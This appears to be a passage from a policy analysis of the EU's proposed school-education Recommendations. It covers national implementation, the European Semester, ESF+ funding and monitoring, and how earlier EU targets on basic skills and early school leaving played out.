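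Some governments want the EU to do more on particular subjects. When ministers adopted their conclusions on teachers and AI in May, one country asked for European investment to reduce dependence on outside suppliers. In November Romania, supported by seven other countries, called for education that strengthens democracy. Its approach combines basic skills with citizenship, media literacy and teacher training. The Dutch government, a founder of EDU-EDIC, put more stress on what staff know. It wrote to parliament that schools and teachers need the knowledge to make sound and lasting choices about digital tools (1848.nl, *Oprichting EDU-EDIC, Europese samenwerking digitale autonomie in het funderend onderwijs*, 2026).

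The European Parliament can influence the package mainly through the EU's next long-term budget, in which it already wants more funding for Erasmus+. On his November trip, Romania's education minister met Siegfried Mureșan, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on that budget.

Teachers' unions mainly want more public investment, but some education groups also object to the EU's economic arguments for schooling. LLLPlatform, a network of education organisations, raised this objection to the first human capital Recommendation in *Putting the human in ‘human capital’*. It welcomed the ambition to spend more as overdue, but wanted a policy that responds to people's needs. The objection partly applies to the school package, although Mînzatu defended the package on democratic as well as economic grounds.

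### From the ministry to the classroom

Once the proposals are adopted, each government decides whether to act on them. The decision on tutoring would largely rest with the 16 federal states in Germany and the language communities in Belgium. An education minister also needs the finance minister's agreement and a parliamentary majority for the budget. A new government can cancel the plan a year later.

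National parliaments can make it harder for a minister to ignore advice at home after approving it in Brussels. The Dutch government sends parliament its position before a Council meeting and a report afterwards, and members can ask questions, according to an internal note from the Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). This works only if members ask about the Recommendation again when they debate the school budget.

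Some governments will act before the Council does. The Dutch government sent parliament its own plan for language and other basic skills on 16 October, three weeks before the Commission presented the package. Dutch results had fallen below the average of all countries in PISA 2025, according to 1848.nl's *Versterkingsagenda Taal en andere basisvaardigheden* (2026). A Recommendation could help the minister defend such a plan in budget talks, but it could not have caused the Dutch plan. When the Commission later counts national reforms that match its advice, it should consider that some may have been planned independently.

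Money for tutoring may then pass through a region or municipality before it reaches a school. A local authority might divide it among so many schools that each can afford a tutor for only one morning a week. The head teacher has to find that tutor and free a room. If nobody suitable applies, the school may spend the money on something else or send it back, even though every level of government above it supported tutoring.

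### The European Semester

The European Semester sets priorities for reform and investment and checks public finances, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to boost economic competitiveness through ‘European Semester’ budgetary process*. The Commission publishes general priorities in November. In spring it analyses and drafts recommendations for each country, which the Council usually adopts in July. Governments can then take the recommendations into account in their budgets for the following year.

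This allows education advice to reach finance ministries. The Commission's country reports now cover education and skills systematically, according to ETUCE, and both basic skills and teachers should feature prominently. But each country gets only a few recommendations a year, so those on schools compete for space with those on pensions, taxes and energy.

The Commission opened the new cycle on 24 November with a proposal for a second Council Recommendation on human capital, COM(2026) 959. In the introduction, it describes the school package as a way to help countries connect education with economic, budgetary, employment, digital, health and social policy. The aim is to narrow the gap between fast technological change and slow school reform.

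On basic skills and teachers, the new proposal builds on the first human capital Recommendation, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and says "remains valid". The first Recommendation aims partly to strengthen basic skills and also covers the appeal of teaching. The new proposal lists teachers among the shortage occupations but otherwise mainly adds material on clean energy, defence and AI. This could make schools a lower priority, or it could help an education minister argue that a country short of engineers should first improve its mathematics lessons.

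The first human capital text went to education ministers in January 2026, before employment ministers adopted it in March. If the second follows the same timetable, governments may agree on it before they agree on the two school Recommendations.

#### A possible link to EU money

The Semester would have more force if EU funding depended on it. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Dombrovskis*, from November 2025, Mînzatu said that the country-specific recommendations would form the basis of governments' national plans in the next long-term budget. The Commission wants each country to draw up one plan covering several EU funds, including those for regions, farming and social policy, with payments tied to agreed steps.

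For example, the Council might recommend that Bulgaria reduce underachievement. Bulgaria's plan could promise tutors in 500 schools by a set date, and the country would receive part of its money once they were in place. That would be a much stronger incentive than a Recommendation alone. Pupils could still learn little with the tutors in place, so the plan should also include an evaluation. The EU has not yet agreed the rules for these plans, and governments may loosen the link between payments and such commitments.

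The Semester can also work against increases in education spending, because it enforces the EU's limits on public spending and deficits. One part of the Commission may tell a government to invest more in teachers while another tells it to slow spending growth. ETUCE wants the EU to exempt education investment from restrictive budget criteria. That would remove the conflict, but finance ministers would have to agree on what counts as investment, and national accounts treat teachers' salaries as running costs, whatever their long-term benefits.

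### The European Social Fund Plus and monitoring

The European Social Fund Plus (ESF+) is the EU's main fund for employment, social inclusion and skills, with about €99 billion for 2021–2027. It is better suited than Erasmus+ to funding large national programmes, such as extra lessons or assistants in thousands of schools. Italy, for instance, has used EU social funds for extra lessons in low-performing schools in the south.

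In its July plans for the package, the European Commission named the European Social Fund Plus (ESF+) as a fund it could use to address underachievement and problems in the teaching profession, but it did not promise new money. National and regional authorities choose ESF+ projects under programmes that the Commission approves. The EU pays up to 85% of the cost in the poorest regions and usually 40% in the richest, and domestic public budgets generally cover most of the rest. Because the current fund is near its end, a government that wants to start tutoring in 2027 may have to take the money from another project.

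The Commission's Education and Training Monitor compares national school systems each year. It includes a dashboard on teachers, and the Commission plans another on citizenship education. Civil servants can use these figures to show a minister that neighbouring countries are doing better, but a government that does badly faces no consequences beyond bad press.

The Monitor will also have no new PISA scores until the 2029 results, which will probably come out in 2030, the target year. Until then, the Commission could ask governments to report simpler facts, such as how many pupils receive tutoring and how many tutors have left. These figures would show early on whether a government had acted, though not whether pupils had learned more.

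### What happened after earlier targets and advice

The EU has missed its targets for basic skills twice. In 2003 ministers agreed to cut the share of weak readers among 15-year-olds by a fifth between 2000 and 2010, from about 21% to 17%. The share was still about 20% in 2009. Ministers then aimed to bring the share of underachieving pupils below 15% in reading, mathematics and science by 2020. In 2018, the last PISA test before that date, 22.5% of pupils underachieved in reading, 22.9% in mathematics and 22.3% in science. Only Estonia, Ireland, Finland and Poland were below 15% in reading. In 2021 ministers kept the 15% limit and moved the date to 2030.

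Advice on early school leaving has a better record. In 2011 the Council recommended that governments adopt comprehensive strategies to keep young people in education. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds who had left with at most lower secondary education fell from almost 14% in 2010 to just under 10% in 2020, roughly the EU's target. In a 2019 study for the Commission, *Assessment of the Implementation of the 2011 Council Recommendation on Policies to Reduce Early School Leaving*, Donlevy and colleagues concluded that the Recommendation and related EU support had encouraged national reforms, though more in some countries than in others.

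The whole fall cannot be attributed to the Recommendation, because the financial crisis had destroyed many jobs for young people, especially in Spain, which made staying at school more attractive. Ministries can also influence early leaving more easily than reading. They can extend compulsory schooling or open more vocational courses, while better reading depends on what thousands of teachers do in their lessons.

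The EU has tied funding to such advice before. In 2014–2020, countries where early school leaving was a problem needed a strategy against it to receive certain EU social funds for education. Romania adopted one in 2015. Its rate of early school leaving fell from 19.1% that year to 15.6% in 2020, but it missed its national target of 11.3%, and by 2024 the rate had risen to 16.8%. The funding condition helped to produce a national strategy but did not ensure that enough changed in the villages where many pupils drop out.

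Public comparison can also change policy without money or law. Germany's poor results in the first PISA test caused a national scandal in 2001. The federal states then agreed on common educational standards, and the federal government offered €4 billion for all-day schools. The share of weak readers fell from 22.6% in 2000 to 14.5% in 2012, but had risen above 25% by 2022. Martens and Niemann (2013), in *When Do Numbers Count?*, compared Germany's reaction with that of the United States, where average results caused much less debate. They argued that a ranking has the most effect when it contradicts a country's self-image in a field it considers important. Another disappointing report may not shock a country that has had bad results for 20 years.

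Sceptics argue that governments follow European advice mostly when they already planned to do what it recommends. In *New Modes of Governance, the Open Method of Co-ordination and Other Fashionable Red Herring* (2006), Idema and Kelemen found little evidence that the EU's system of shared targets and peer review had changed national policies. They doubted that it could shame governments, because few voters heard about it. Darvas and Leandro (2015), economists at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found that countries followed Semester recommendations no more often than those of the OECD, which has no comparable coordination process. The European Court of Auditors (2020) reported that governments had fully or substantially carried out about a quarter of their Semester recommendations from 2011 to 2018 and made some progress on another 44%.

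The sceptics are probably right that advice alone has little effect. The German and Romanian cases suggest that it has more effect when voters are already worried or when funding depends on taking a specific step. PISA 2025 may have worried voters in some countries, but neither of the two school proposals offers money to governments that follow it.

The closest precedent is the 2022 Recommendation on Pathways to School Success, which replaced an earlier text on early school leaving and added underachievement in basic skills. It recommends strategies that combine prevention, early help and second chances. The Commission's lukewarm assessment of it and the next PISA test both came less than three years after its adoption, too soon to fairly judge reforms that might take a decade. To learn more from the new Recommendation, the Commission could ask each government to publish a plan by a fixed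 date, with costs and a first measure to test. Researchers could then see which governments had acted and whether their measures had worked.
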